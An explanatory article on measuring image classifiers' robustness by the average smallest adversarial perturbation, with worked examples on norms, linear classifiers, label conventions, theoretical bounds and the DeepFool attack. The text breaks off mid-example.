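# Measuring a neural network's robustness by its average smallest adversarial perturbation, and how this relates to random noise

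## The distance from an input to the decision boundary

A classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed set of classes. An image classifier, for example, takes the pixel values of a photograph and returns a label such as "whale" or "turtle". Neural networks classify ordinary photographs well, but Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make a network change its answer by altering the pixels so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation. One way to measure a classifier's robustness is to find the smallest perturbation that changes its decision for each input, then average the sizes of these perturbations over many inputs. A small average means that typical inputs lie close to points where the classifier gives a different answer. Random noise can also change a label, though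 usually only when it is much larger, and its size can be measured on the same scale.

An input x is a list of d numbers, the coordinates of a point in d-dimensional space. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 3,072 because each of its 1,024 pixels has three colour values, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. For each class k, the classifier computes a score f_k(x), and the class with the highest score is the predicted label of x. This may differ from the true label, which is the class x belongs to.

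The predicted label is constant over regions of the input space, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs at which it changes. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, define the boundary between classes i and j as the set of points where the two scores are equal, f_i(x) = f_j(x). With three or more classes, only the parts of this set where i and j share the top score separate one predicted label from another. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) states that, for a two-class network with smooth activation functions, the boundary is almost certainly a surface with one dimension fewer than the input space. It is a curve if the inputs lie in a plane and has 3,071 dimensions if they are small colour images, but in either case the distance from an input to the boundary is a single number.

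### The size of a change

Let r be the list of changes to the coordinates, so that x becomes x + r. A norm condenses r into one number, and the usual choices belong to the family of ℓp norms:

‖r‖_p = (|r₁|^p + … + |r_d|^p)^(1/p)

The ℓp norm of a change r is its Euclidean length when p = 2 and the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates when p = 1. As p grows, the norm approaches the largest absolute change to any coordinate, which is the ℓ∞ norm. Researchers also use ℓ0, the number of coordinates that change, though it is not strictly a norm because doubling r does not double it. For example, r = (−2.4, −3.2) has size 4 in ℓ2, 5.6 in ℓ1, 3.2 in ℓ∞ and 2 in ℓ0.

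A limit on ℓ∞ allows a slight shift in every pixel at once, whereas a limit on ℓ0 allows drastic changes to a few pixels. For an input with d coordinates, the ℓ2 size of a change is between 1 and √d times its ℓ∞ size. Shifting all 3,072 coordinates of a small colour image by 8/255 is a change of about 0.03 in ℓ∞ and 1.74 in ℓ2. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, compare the two norms at length and conclude that the right choice depends on the application.

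Once the norm is settled, the minimal perturbation of an input x is

Δ(x) = the smallest ‖r‖ for which x + r has a different predicted label from x

and the mean minimal perturbation is its average over the distribution μ that the inputs come from:

ρ_adv = E[Δ(x)], with x drawn from μ

In practice, one averages over a finite set of test inputs. Geometrically, Δ(x) is the distance from x to the decision boundary, where a point exactly on the boundary counts as having switched class. The definition does not use the true label, and x + r does not have to resemble anything in the data. Fawzi and colleagues allow it to be any point in the input space, while some later definitions require each pixel to stay within its valid range.

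### The exact distance for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier with two classes, a short argument gives Δ(x) exactly. Such a classifier computes a single score f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b a constant, and the predicted label depends only on the sign of the score. To reach the boundary, r has to cancel the score, so w·r = −f(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality |w·r| is at most ‖w‖₂‖r‖₂, and therefore no r shorter than |f(x)|/‖w‖₂ is enough. One r of exactly that length does suffice, the one that runs straight along the direction of w, r = −f(x)w/‖w‖₂². Hence, in ℓ2,

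Δ(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂

If w = (3, 4), b = −5 and the input is x = (3, 4), the score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20, the length of w is 5, and the distance to the boundary is 20/5 = 4. The smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary is −(20/25)(3, 4) = (−2.4, −3.2). It moves x to (0.6, 0.8), where the score is 1.8 + 3.2 − 5 = 0. Multiplying w and b by ten would multiply the score by ten but leave the distance at 4, so a high raw score is not evidence of robustness.

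For other norms, Hölder's inequality replaces Cauchy–Schwarz, and the divisor becomes ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, prove this by growing a ball around x until it touches the boundary. In ℓ∞ the ball is a cube, one of its corners touches first, and the divisor is ‖w‖₁ = 3 + 4 = 7. In ℓ1 the ball is a diamond with its corners on the axes, and the divisor is the largest weight, 4. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) uses a formula from earlier work by Melachrinoudis, in which the smallest perturbation changes coordinate i in proportion to |w_i|^(q−1). In ℓ∞, where q = 1, every coordinate with a non-zero weight moves by the same amount. In ℓ1, only the coordinate with the largest weight changes.

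The table gives the results for x = (3, 4). Its last column is for a second classifier, whose score, 5x₁ + 5, is also 20 for this input.

| Norm | Distance, score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 | Smallest change | Distance, score 5x₁ + 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 4 | (−2.4, −3.2) | 4 |
| ℓ∞ | 20/7 ≈ 2.86 | (−20/7, −20/7) | 4 |
| ℓ1 | 5 | (0, −5) | 4 |

The boundary of the second classifier is the vertical line x₁ = −1, which is 4 away from x in all three norms. So the two classifiers are equally robust in ℓ2, the second is more robust in ℓ∞, and the first is more robust in ℓ1. A published distance, or a ranking of classifiers by distance, is therefore hard to use without its norm.

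Limits on the inputs can also change the distance. If coordinates could not be negative, the ℓ1 change (0, −5) would not be allowed, because it moves x to (3, −1). The smallest allowed change would then be (−4/3, −4), and the distance would rise from 5 to 16/3. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) includes such limits in its definition of the minimal perturbation.

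With more than two classes, every rival class contributes a boundary of its own. Suppose class c has the highest score at x, and the scores are f_k(x) = w_k·x + b_k. The region with predicted label c is then a polyhedron with flat faces, as Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, explain, and Δ(x) is the distance to the nearest face:

Δ(x) = the minimum over k ≠ c of (f_c(x) − f_k(x)) / ‖w_c − w_k‖₂

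The class with the nearest decision boundary may have a lower score than the second-highest-scoring class. Suppose one class scores 2 below the predicted class c, and its weights differ from those of c by a vector of length 1. Another class scores 6 below c, and its weights differ by a vector of length 6. Dividing each score gap by the corresponding length gives distances of 2 and 1, so the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction leads to the lower-scoring of the two classes.

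A neural network has no such formula because its scores change at different rates at different inputs, so the condition on r involves the whole non-linear network. Croce and Hein describe the exact problem as non-convex and NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the network grows. Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero. These networks are linear within each of many small regions, so the linear formula is exact for them only if the nearest boundary lies in the same region as x. In other cases, researchers rely on search algorithms, called attacks. The size of any label-changing perturbation that an attack finds is an upper bound on Δ(x).

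### Where the measure came from

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest ℓ2 change that would give an image a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. They called the exact computation a hard problem and approximated it. Their tables report the average distortion as a root mean square per pixel, ‖r‖₂/√d. For several models trained on MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, the averages ranged from 0.058 to 0.14. Multiplying by √784 = 28 gives ℓ2 distances of about 1.6 to 3.9. For AlexNet, a much larger network that classifies photographs, the average over 64 images was about 0.0065, which is less than two steps on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary digital image.

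Fawzi and colleagues introduced the formal definition of ρ_adv for two classes and the ℓ2 norm, and used it to prove limits on how robust whole families of classifiers can be. Later in 2015, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues extended it to many classes, divided each distance by the norm of the image, and applied the resulting measure to two large networks for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

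Researchers still measure boundary distances this way. Paiton and colleagues took 100 test images and searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for dozens of directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next. For the networks they examined, Δ(x) is therefore the shortest of many short distances to the boundary rather than a fluke in one direction.

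### Robust accuracy and the margin

Most published evaluations instead report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation of size up to a fixed ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) gives the customary sizes for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 colour images in ten classes, as 0.5 in ℓ2, 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 12 in ℓ1. Robust accuracy depends on the true labels, so an input that the classifier already gets wrong counts as a failure at every ε.

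Robust accuracy and ρ_adv can rank classifiers differently. Suppose classifier A labels four inputs correctly, with minimal perturbations of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 3.4, and classifier B labels the same four correctly with a minimal perturbation of 0.8 on each. The means are 1.0 and 0.8, which favours A. At ε = 0.5, robust accuracy is 25% for A and 100% for B, which favours B. At ε = 1, A is still at 25% but B falls to zero, so A ranks higher again. Rankings of real models also change with ε. When Scionis and colleagues moved ε away from its customary ℓ2 value, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 models shifted by at least five places.

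The distances for all correctly labelled inputs are enough to compute robust accuracy at any ε, which Croce and Hein give as a reason to search for minimal perturbations. Robust accuracy at a single ε shows only how many of the distances exceed ε, not by how much. It is still the more direct measure when an application sets a real limit on how far an input can change. Scionis and colleagues regard the perturbation sizes in current benchmarks as arbitrary.

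The margin of a support vector machine (SVM) is an older measure similar to ρ_adv. An SVM is trained to place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points, and the margin is the distance to those points. Because the margin is a minimum and ρ_adv is an average, a single point close to the boundary can determine the margin but barely change ρ_adv. In the example above, B has the larger minimum (0.8, against 0.2 for A), although A has the larger mean. Kernel SVMs first map the inputs into another space, and their margin is a distance in that space, while Δ(x) is a distance between inputs.

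Even the largest margin that a family of classifiers allows may be small. Fawzi and colleagues constructed a task with square images of d pixels, in which one class contains a vertical line and the other a horizontal line. They also added a small constant a to every pixel of the first class and subtracted it from every pixel of the second. A linear classifier that uses only the total brightness separates the classes without error, and every image lies √d·a from its boundary. No error-free linear classifier can have a larger ρ_adv, because for two equally common classes ρ_adv cannot exceed half the distance between the class means, which here is √d·a. None can have a larger margin either, because the margin is the smallest distance to the boundary and cannot exceed the average. For images of 2 by 2 pixels with a = 0.05, the distance is 0.1. A quadratic classifier that responds to the direction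 of the line is also error-free, and its distance is 1/√2, or about 0.71. *The Robustness of Deep Networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) uses the same task to argue that a maximum-margin classifier can still have a low ρ_adv.

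## Why the measure uses the classifier and the data, not the true labels

The minimal perturbation Δ(x) depends on where a classifier changes its answer, not on whether its original answer was correct. Fawzi and colleagues contrast ρ_adv with the risk R(f), which is the probability that a classifier f gives the wrong label to an input drawn from the data distribution μ. Both quantities depend on the data and the classifier, but only the risk also depends on the true labels. ρ_adv therefore measures a classifier's stability separately from its accuracy. For example, swapping the two class labels in a data set would make a previously perfect classifier wrong about every input but leave its ρ_adv unchanged.

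### Two classifiers that make no errors

The task with vertical and horizontal lines is small enough to work through by hand when the images are 2 by 2 pixels. The left column is x₁ and x₂ from top to bottom, and the right column is x₃ and x₄. With a = 0.05, a vertical line on the left is (1.05, 1.05, 0.05, 0.05), and a horizontal line at the top is (0.95, −0.05, 0.95, −0.05). There are four images, two in each class.

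The linear classifier, which uses only the total brightness, is:

f_lin(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/2 − 1

The classifier's score is 0.1 for both vertical lines and −0.1 for both horizontal ones. The weight vector has length 1, so the absolute value of each score is the distance to the boundary. The smallest perturbation shifts each pixel by 0.05, which is hardly visible.

The quadratic classifier compares pixels with each other:

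f_quad(x) = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₄ = (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃)

Its score is 1 for vertical lines and −1 for horizontal ones, whatever the value of a. The boundary is where the score is zero, and the product on the right is zero when two diagonally opposite pixels are equal. In all four images the pixels of each diagonal pair differ by exactly 1, so the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary moves both pixels of one pair to their midpoint. For the vertical line on the left, r = (0, −½, ½, 0) does this, with length 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. The resulting image, (1.05, 0.55, 0.55, 0.05), no longer shows a vertical line.

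Both classifiers label all four images correctly, so accuracy on these data cannot distinguish them, but their mean minimal perturbations differ by a factor of seven. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that, at comparable risk, a larger ρ_adv indicates that a classifier has learned a stronger concept. In this example, the stronger concept is the direction of the line, and the weaker one is a faint difference in brightness.

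On real images, accuracy and ρ_adv do not always rise together. Fawzi and colleagues trained SVMs on images scaled to length 1. For handwritten fours and fives, replacing a linear SVM with a quadratic one cut the test error from 7% to 1% and raised ρ_adv from 0.08 to 0.19. For photographs of airplanes and automobiles, the same replacement cut the error from 21.3% to 15.3%, but ρ_adv fell from 0.04 to 0.03. They also compared neural networks with one, two and three hidden layers on CIFAR-10, stopping training early where necessary so that all three had an error of about 35%. Relative to image size, ρ_adv grew clearly from one layer to two but only marginally from two to three.

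### Inputs that the classifier already gets wrong

Because the definition does not use true labels, a misclassified input counts like any other. Fawzi and colleagues point out that Szegedy and colleagues used a slightly different definition, the average perturbation needed to misclassify an input. Under that definition, an input that is already misclassified needs no perturbation, so it counts as zero. Other researchers leave such inputs out. For example, *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) measures how often attacks succeed on correctly classified test images only.

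Suppose a classifier labels four inputs correctly, with minimal perturbations of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1, and mislabels a fifth, which lies 1.8 from the boundary.

| Convention for the misclassified input | What it adds to the sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Its distance to the boundary | 1.8 | 5.0/5 = 1.0 |
| Zero | 0 | 3.2/5 = 0.64 |
| Left out | nothing | 3.2/4 = 0.8 |

A second classifier that labels all five inputs correctly, with a minimal perturbation of 0.7 on each, has a mean of 0.7 under every convention. It ranks above the first classifier if misclassified inputs count as zero and below it otherwise.

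Each convention has a drawback. With two classes, the smallest perturbation of a misclassified input always corrects the error, so the 1.8 in the example measures how large a change is needed to correct a wrong answer. Counting wrong inputs as zero avoids this, but the result is then the left-out mean multiplied by the accuracy (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64), which mixes robustness with accuracy again. Leaving wrong inputs out means that two classifiers with different errors are averaged over different inputs. The choice will rarely matter much for a classifier with 1% errors, but it could for the SVMs with errors of 15% or 20%, so papers should state which convention their mean follows. Fawzi and colleagues' convention always gives at least as large a value as Szegedy and colleagues', so any upper limit on the first also holds for the second.

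Only the distance convention works without labels. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) uses the same definition of mean robustness and notes that one can approximate it on unlabelled data. This helps when labels are expensive and inputs are plentiful. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) uses the convention to measure distances on computer-generated images, which have no recorded true class. The unlabelled inputs must still come from the distribution of interest, since ρ_adv is an average over that distribution.

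### Classifiers that hardly ever change their answer

A constant classifier gives every input the same label, so no perturbation changes its output and its ρ_adv is infinite, even though it mislabels half the inputs in a balanced two-class task. A classifier that isn't constant can also have a large ρ_adv without being accurate. For example, if all the data lie within a distance M of the origin, a linear classifier whose boundary is 100M from the origin gives them all the same label and has a ρ_adv of at least 99M.

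Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge the constant classifier and take it as further evidence that risk and robustness are distinct. In practice, following their advice to compare ρ_adv only between classifiers with comparable risk avoids the problem, since a classifier with a 50% error rate would not be compared with one at 5%. But ρ_adv alone is not enough to choose between classifiers.

Using the true labels does not by itself remove the problem. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the true class alternates from one interval of width ε to the next. A classifier that follows the true class exactly makes no errors, but every input lies within ε of a point where its answer changes, so its robust accuracy at ε is zero. A constant classifier has a robust accuracy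 of 50%, so it scores higher on this measure too.

The same paper splits the robust error, which is one minus robust accuracy, into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error, or risk, is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong before any perturbation. The boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but that are within ε of the boundary. For the five inputs in the table above and ε = 0.8, the natural error is 1/5 and the boundary error is 2/5 (the inputs at 0.5 and 0.7), giving a robust error of 3/5. In the example with alternating intervals, the exact classifier has a natural error of 0 and a boundary error of 1, while the constant classifier has a natural error of 1/2 and a boundary error of 0.

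The boundary error still depends on the labels, because it counts only correctly classified inputs. Without that condition it becomes the share of all inputs with Δ(x) ≤ ε, which needs no labels and exceeds the boundary error by at most the natural error. Zhang and colleagues' training method, TRADES, also leaves the labels out of its robustness term. One term of its objective compares the score at x with the true label, and the other compares it with the score at the worst nearby x′. A weight λ sets the balance between them. In the interval example, the trained classifier tends towards the exact classifier as λ grows and towards the constant one as λ shrinks to zero.

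One criticism of the label-free term is that it draws x and x′ together even when the classifier is wrong about x. A later method, MART, treats misclassified inputs separately for this reason. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) repeats the criticism but holds that learning to be stable around natural inputs should not inherently require labels.

### Perturbations that change the true class

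In the interval example, the exact classifier gets a low robustness score because its answer changes exactly where the true class does. Similarly, in the line images, the smallest perturbation for the quadratic classifier turns a clear vertical line into an image with no line in either direction, and doubling that perturbation to (0, −1, 1, 0) produces a clear horizontal line. A classifier that still answered "vertical" for the horizontal line would be wrong, but the mistake would raise its ρ_adv.

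Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues studied this failure on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). For each of 100 test digits, they found the closest training image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the digit within a fixed ℓ∞ limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. With a limit of 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, 37% of the automated alterations and 88% of the handmade ones succeeded.

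They then tested a network that provably gives the correct original label for 87% of the MNIST test digits under every ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated examples, the network kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the handmade examples, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is valid, but the label it guarantees is often no longer correct. Among the automated alterations that changed people's answers, an ordinary network agreed with people on 51%, while every robust network in the six-model comparison agreed with them on between 8% and 27%.

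A network can be very accurate on ordinary digits but insensitive to what they depict. Tramèr and colleagues suggest this is because data sets contain stable, predictive features that people don't rely on. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign that a digit is an eight, and remains so under ℓ∞ changes of 0.4, although it should have little to do with being an eight.

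A better norm would only partly solve the problem, which arises when some input of a different class is closer to x than some input of the same class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance for which this never happens is as hard as solving the classification task. In one of their examples with photographs, an ℓ2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size leaves the bird clearly recognisable.

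The objection matters most for classifiers that are already very robust. Szegedy and colleagues' perturbations of photographs were too small for people to notice, so a changed prediction is a real error whenever the original one was right. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 and 32/255 can alter what people see, whereas the customary limit is 8/255. Fawzi and colleagues call a classifier non-robust at x only if Δ(x) is no larger than some size η below which people would still give x the same label, but η is hard to choose. The problem also affects less robust networks. On MNIST, even networks trained to resist ℓ∞ changes below 0.1 did worse than an ordinary network on the altered digits.

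### Three definitions of a successful perturbation

In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sort the literature's definitions of a successful attack by what they compare the prediction for the perturbed input with. Here h is the classifier, c is the function that gives the true class, x is the original input, and x′ is the perturbed input. Under each definition, robustness is the average distance from x to the nearest x′ that counts as a successful attack.

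| Definition | x′ counts when | Distance if h is already wrong about x | Robustness of a perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | distance to the decision boundary | finite |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | 0 | finite |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | 0 | infinite |

ρ_adv is the prediction-change version. The corrupted-instance version matches the convention that counts misclassified inputs as zero, although Diochnos and colleagues themselves place Szegedy and colleagues' work under prediction change. A perfect classifier has infinite error-region robustness because no x′ exists about which it is wrong.

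If the classifier is right about x, then h(x) = c(x), and the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions coincide. If the true class also stays the same for every x′ close enough to x to matter, all three definitions coincide. Both conditions are plausible for a good image classifier and imperceptible changes, but neither holds in general. Diochnos and colleagues show how much the definitions can differ when these conditions fail, using a task simple enough for exact formulas.

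Their inputs are strings of n bits, all equally likely, and the size of a perturbation is the number of bits it flips. The true class is positive when every bit in some fixed set is 1. The classifier has the same form but may use a different set. Let |c| and |h| be the sizes of the two sets. To turn a negative prediction positive, an attacker has to switch on all the bits in the classifier's set that are 0, which is about half of them. To turn a positive prediction negative, one flip is enough. The prediction-change robustness is therefore exactly

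|h|/2 + 2^(−|h|)

For example, when |h| = 2, the strings 11, 10 and 01 need one flip and 00 needs two, so the average is 5/4. The corrupted-instance robustness also grows in proportion to |h|. The error-region robustness grows in proportion to the smaller of |h| and |c|, unless the two sets are identical, in which case it is infinite.

The experiments used strings of n = 100 bits and averaged each result over 500 runs. The learning algorithm FIND-S starts with all 100 bits in its set and removes any bit that is 0 in a positive training example. When the true set has 20 or more bits, fewer than one string in a million is positive, so the 7,232 training examples almost never include one and the classifier keeps all 100 bits. The classifier is still almost always right, because almost every string is negative. Its prediction-change and corrupted-instance robustness are both about 50, while its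 error-region robustness is about half the size of the true set, or 10 for a true set of 20 bits.

The gap arises because an attacker can switch on the roughly ten bits of the true set that are 0. This makes the true class positive, but the classifier still outputs "negative" because many of the other bits it uses are 0. Tramèr and colleagues produced the same failure with altered digits. A measure based on prediction change cannot detect this failure because the prediction stays the same.

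A second algorithm swaps bits in and out of a small set, which has at most eight bits at the accuracy that Diochnos and colleagues required. With this algorithm, all three definitions gave nearly the same value for true sets of 20 bits or more, about 4 by the formula. So the choice of definition can change the result fivefold or hardly at all, even for classifiers with very few errors.

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default because only it guarantees that x′ is misclassified. They accept that the others can serve as approximations when the true class of x′ is unknown. For images, it is nearly always unknown unless someone asks people about each perturbed image, as Tramèr and colleagues did. This is a good reason to compute ρ_adv and then check a sample of the perturbed images for changes in their true class.

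### Upper limits set by the data

The true labels are needed to work out how large ρ_adv can be for an accurate classifier. An example is a linear classifier f(x) = w·x with ‖w‖₂ = 1 and no constant term, applied to data that lies within a distance M of the origin and has two equally common classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. An input's distance from the boundary is y·f(x) if the classifier labels it correctly and −y·f(x) if it doesn't.

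The average of y·f(x) over all inputs is half the difference between the mean scores of the two classes. Because w has length 1, this is at most half the distance between the class means m₁ and m₋₁. The average counts misclassified inputs with a minus sign, however, so ρ_adv exceeds it by twice their contribution. No input is more than M from a boundary through the origin, which gives Fawzi and colleagues' bound:

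ρ_adv ≤ ½‖m₁ − m₋₁‖₂ + 2M·R(f)

If the classifier has a constant term, its boundary need not pass through the origin, and 4M replaces 2M.

Averaging the 2 by 2 line images over the possible positions of the line removes its direction. The mean vertical image is a uniform grey of 0.55, and the mean horizontal image is a uniform grey of 0.45. The distance between these means is 0.2, which gives the limit of 0.1 for error-free linear classifiers. The brightness classifier has a constant term, but the second part of the bound is still zero because the classifier's risk is zero.

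The bound loosens quickly as errors increase. M is about 1.49 for these images, so a risk of 5% would add 0.15 to the limit for a classifier without a constant term, more than doubling it. The bound is therefore informative mainly for accurate classifiers. It has to be loose for some inaccurate ones, because a nearly constant classifier can have an enormous ρ_adv. On the real images described earlier, the part of the bound that depends on the class means was 0.14 for the digits and 0.06 for the photographs, and the linear SVMs had a robustness of 0.08 and 0.04.

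Quadratic classifiers can use differences between the classes that don't appear in the class means. The bound on their robustness depends on the average of each product x_i·x_j within each class. For the line images with zero risk, this bound is about 2.2, well above the 0.71 that f_quad achieves, so it is far from tight.

Changing only the data can also change ρ_adv. If a rises from 0.05 to 0.1, the brightness classifier's ρ_adv doubles to 0.2, while the quadratic classifier's stays at 0.71. The classifiers and the task are the same as before, and both classifiers still make no errors. A published ρ_adv therefore describes a classifier together with a data distribution, including details such as contrast and scaling.

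Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi derived a limit that holds for every classifier, linear or not, under assumptions about the data. They assume that a function g, called a generator, produces each image from a list z of independent standard normal numbers, as many image-generating networks do. They also assume that g is smooth. In the simplest case, this means that moving z by a distance t moves the image by at most L·t, for some constant L.

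Any classifier of images then also divides up the space of z. Suppose it predicts two labels equally often. If the dividing surface is flat, it passes through the origin, and the distance from z to it is the absolute value of a single standard normal number, which averages √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 however many numbers z contains. By a theorem known as the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, no other division into two equal halves keeps points farther from the boundary on average. Since g stretches distances by at most L,

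ρ_adv ≤ 0.80·L

If z contains k numbers, its length is about √k. With k = 100, L = 1 and images about as long as z, the average perturbation needed is at most 8% of an image's length. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi also show that more than 80% of images have a label-changing perturbation no larger than 2L. If the generator only approximates the real data, the limit on ρ_adv rises by δ, a measure of the average distance between generated and real images when the two are matched as closely as possible.

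Unlike the linear bound, this bound does not involve the true labels. It depends on how often the classifier predicts each label, which is also why it does not limit the robustness of the constant classifier. If the classifier predicts all classes equally often, the bound falls slowly as the number of classes grows.

For CIFAR-10, with a generator that takes 100 numbers as input, the theory predicts that at least a quarter of images have a label-changing perturbation no larger than 10% of typical image length. On three networks, the measured sizes were between 0.02% and 0.2% of that length, so the theoretical limit is at least fifty times larger than the measured sizes. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi attribute part of this gap to their cautious estimate of the generator's smoothness.

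### Perturbed inputs that the data could not contain

The measured distances are so small partly because the perturbed image can be any point in the input space. A perturbation may add a faint pattern that no camera would produce, which takes the image outside the support of the data distribution (the set of inputs it can yield). One can instead require the perturbed image to come from the generator. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi call the resulting distance in-distribution robustness. It is never smaller than the unconstrained distance, because the attacker has fewer options, and it is often much larger. For three CIFAR-10 networks, the table gives the distance within which a quarter of images change label, as a share of typical image length.

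| Network | Test error | Within the generator's images | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 5.5% | 0.48% | 0.023% |
| Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.59% | 0.020% |
| Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 16.0% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

Adversarial training multiplied the unconstrained distance by ten but the constrained distance by only 1.4. Most of its benefit was therefore on images that the generator cannot produce.

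In principle, the two distances need not differ by more than a factor of two. Any classifier can be modified to first replace its input with the nearest image the generator can produce and then classify that image. This does not change its labels on generated images, so its accuracy on them stays the same. Suppose x′ lies at a distance r from a generated image x. The generated image nearest to x′ is at most r from x′, and hence at most 2r from x. If the modified classifier labels x′ differently from x, the original classifier must label that nearest image differently from x. A larger gap between the two distances therefore comes from how a network classifies inputs away from the data.

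To find where ordinary adversarial examples lie, Stutz and colleagues created a data set of letters in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, scaled and rotated, so that they knew exactly which images the data could contain. When they took adversarial examples and searched for the nearest possible image of the same letter in the same font, they almost always recovered the original image. This means the perturbations left the set of possible images at nearly a right angle.

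They also trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the training sets grew, test error fell, and attacks confined to possible images succeeded less often. The success rate of unrestricted attacks hardly changed, except against networks with adversarial training. On photographs of faces, the average size of the perturbations led to the same conclusion. Robustness to perturbations confined to possible images is therefore close to another measure of accuracy, while robustness to unrestricted perturbations is largely separate from accuracy, at least when only the amount of training data varies. This supports the unrestricted definition of ρ_adv if the aim is to measure something that test error does not.

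When perturbations stay within the data, the problem of determining the true class also returns, because moving from one possible image to another can turn a five into a six. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) avoided guessing the true class by using drawings of curves, which the network had to classify by whether the curve crosses itself. A program computes the true class from the curve's coordinates and can recompute it after every change. A network trained on 66 million drawings classified 98.75% of new ones correctly.

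When Kindermans and Staats altered the numbers that generate a curve, the most effective attack lowered accuracy only to 94.8%. Larger alterations were less effective because they often changed the true class or made the drawing easier to classify. When they altered the pixels directly, a change that was very hard to see (0.15 in ℓ2 norm) lowered accuracy to 12.86%. Altering the curve mostly caused errors on drawings that were close to the true boundary between the classes and hard for people too, while altering the pixels caused errors on almost any drawing, even an obvious one. They could compute the distance to the true boundary only for changes to the generating numbers, because an arbitrary array of pixels is not a drawing of a curve and has no true class under their rule. The error-region definition therefore doesn't apply to such an input, but ρ_adv does, because it needs only the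 classifier's output.

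## Computing the smallest perturbation with attacks

A successful attack gives only an upper bound on Δ(x), so the average of these bounds is at least the average of Δ(x) over the same inputs. Because no bound is too low, testing more inputs does not cancel the error. A weak attack therefore makes a network look more robust than it is. Proving a lower bound is much harder in practice.

Defensive distillation shows how large the effect can be. This defence trains a second network to imitate the softened outputs of a first one, and it cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Those attacks failed because they missed the nearby boundary. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced stronger attacks that succeeded on every image tried.

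An attack that fails on an input gives no upper bound for it, and leaving such inputs out can bias the mean downward. Suppose two inputs are at distances 1 and 3 from the decision boundary, and an attack finds a perturbation of size 1.2 for the first but fails on the second. The mean over the successes is 1.2, while the true mean is 2. For an input where the attack fails, the distance to any test input with a different predicted label is a valid upper bound, though usually a crude one.

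### DeepFool

For a linear classifier, the distance from an input to the boundary with each rival class is the gap between the two classes' scores divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced in 2015, applies this formula to a network repeatedly. Let c be the predicted label of the original input x, and let x_i be the point after i steps, with x_0 = x.

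1. For every rival class k, compute the gap g_k = f_c(x_i) − f_k(x_i) and the vector w_k = ∇f_k(x_i) − ∇f_c(x_i), where ∇ denotes the gradient, the list of slopes of a score in each coordinate. Together they describe a flat approximation of the boundary between c and k.
2. Choose the class with the smallest g_k/‖w_k‖₂, which has the nearest flat boundary.
3. Move straight to that boundary by adding (g_k/‖w_k‖₂²)·w_k to x_i.
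4. If the network still predicts c, repeat from the new point.
5. Add up all the steps and multiply the total by 1.02. The steps often converge to a point on the boundary, and the extra 2% pushes the input across it.

For other norms, the divisor and the direction of the step change in the same way as in the linear case.

A two-class example with two input coordinates can be worked by hand. The score is f(x) = x₁² + x₂, and the predicted label depends on its sign, so the boundary is the parabola x₂ = −x₁². The input is x = (1, 1.5), with a score of 2.5. The gradient of f is (2x₁, 1).

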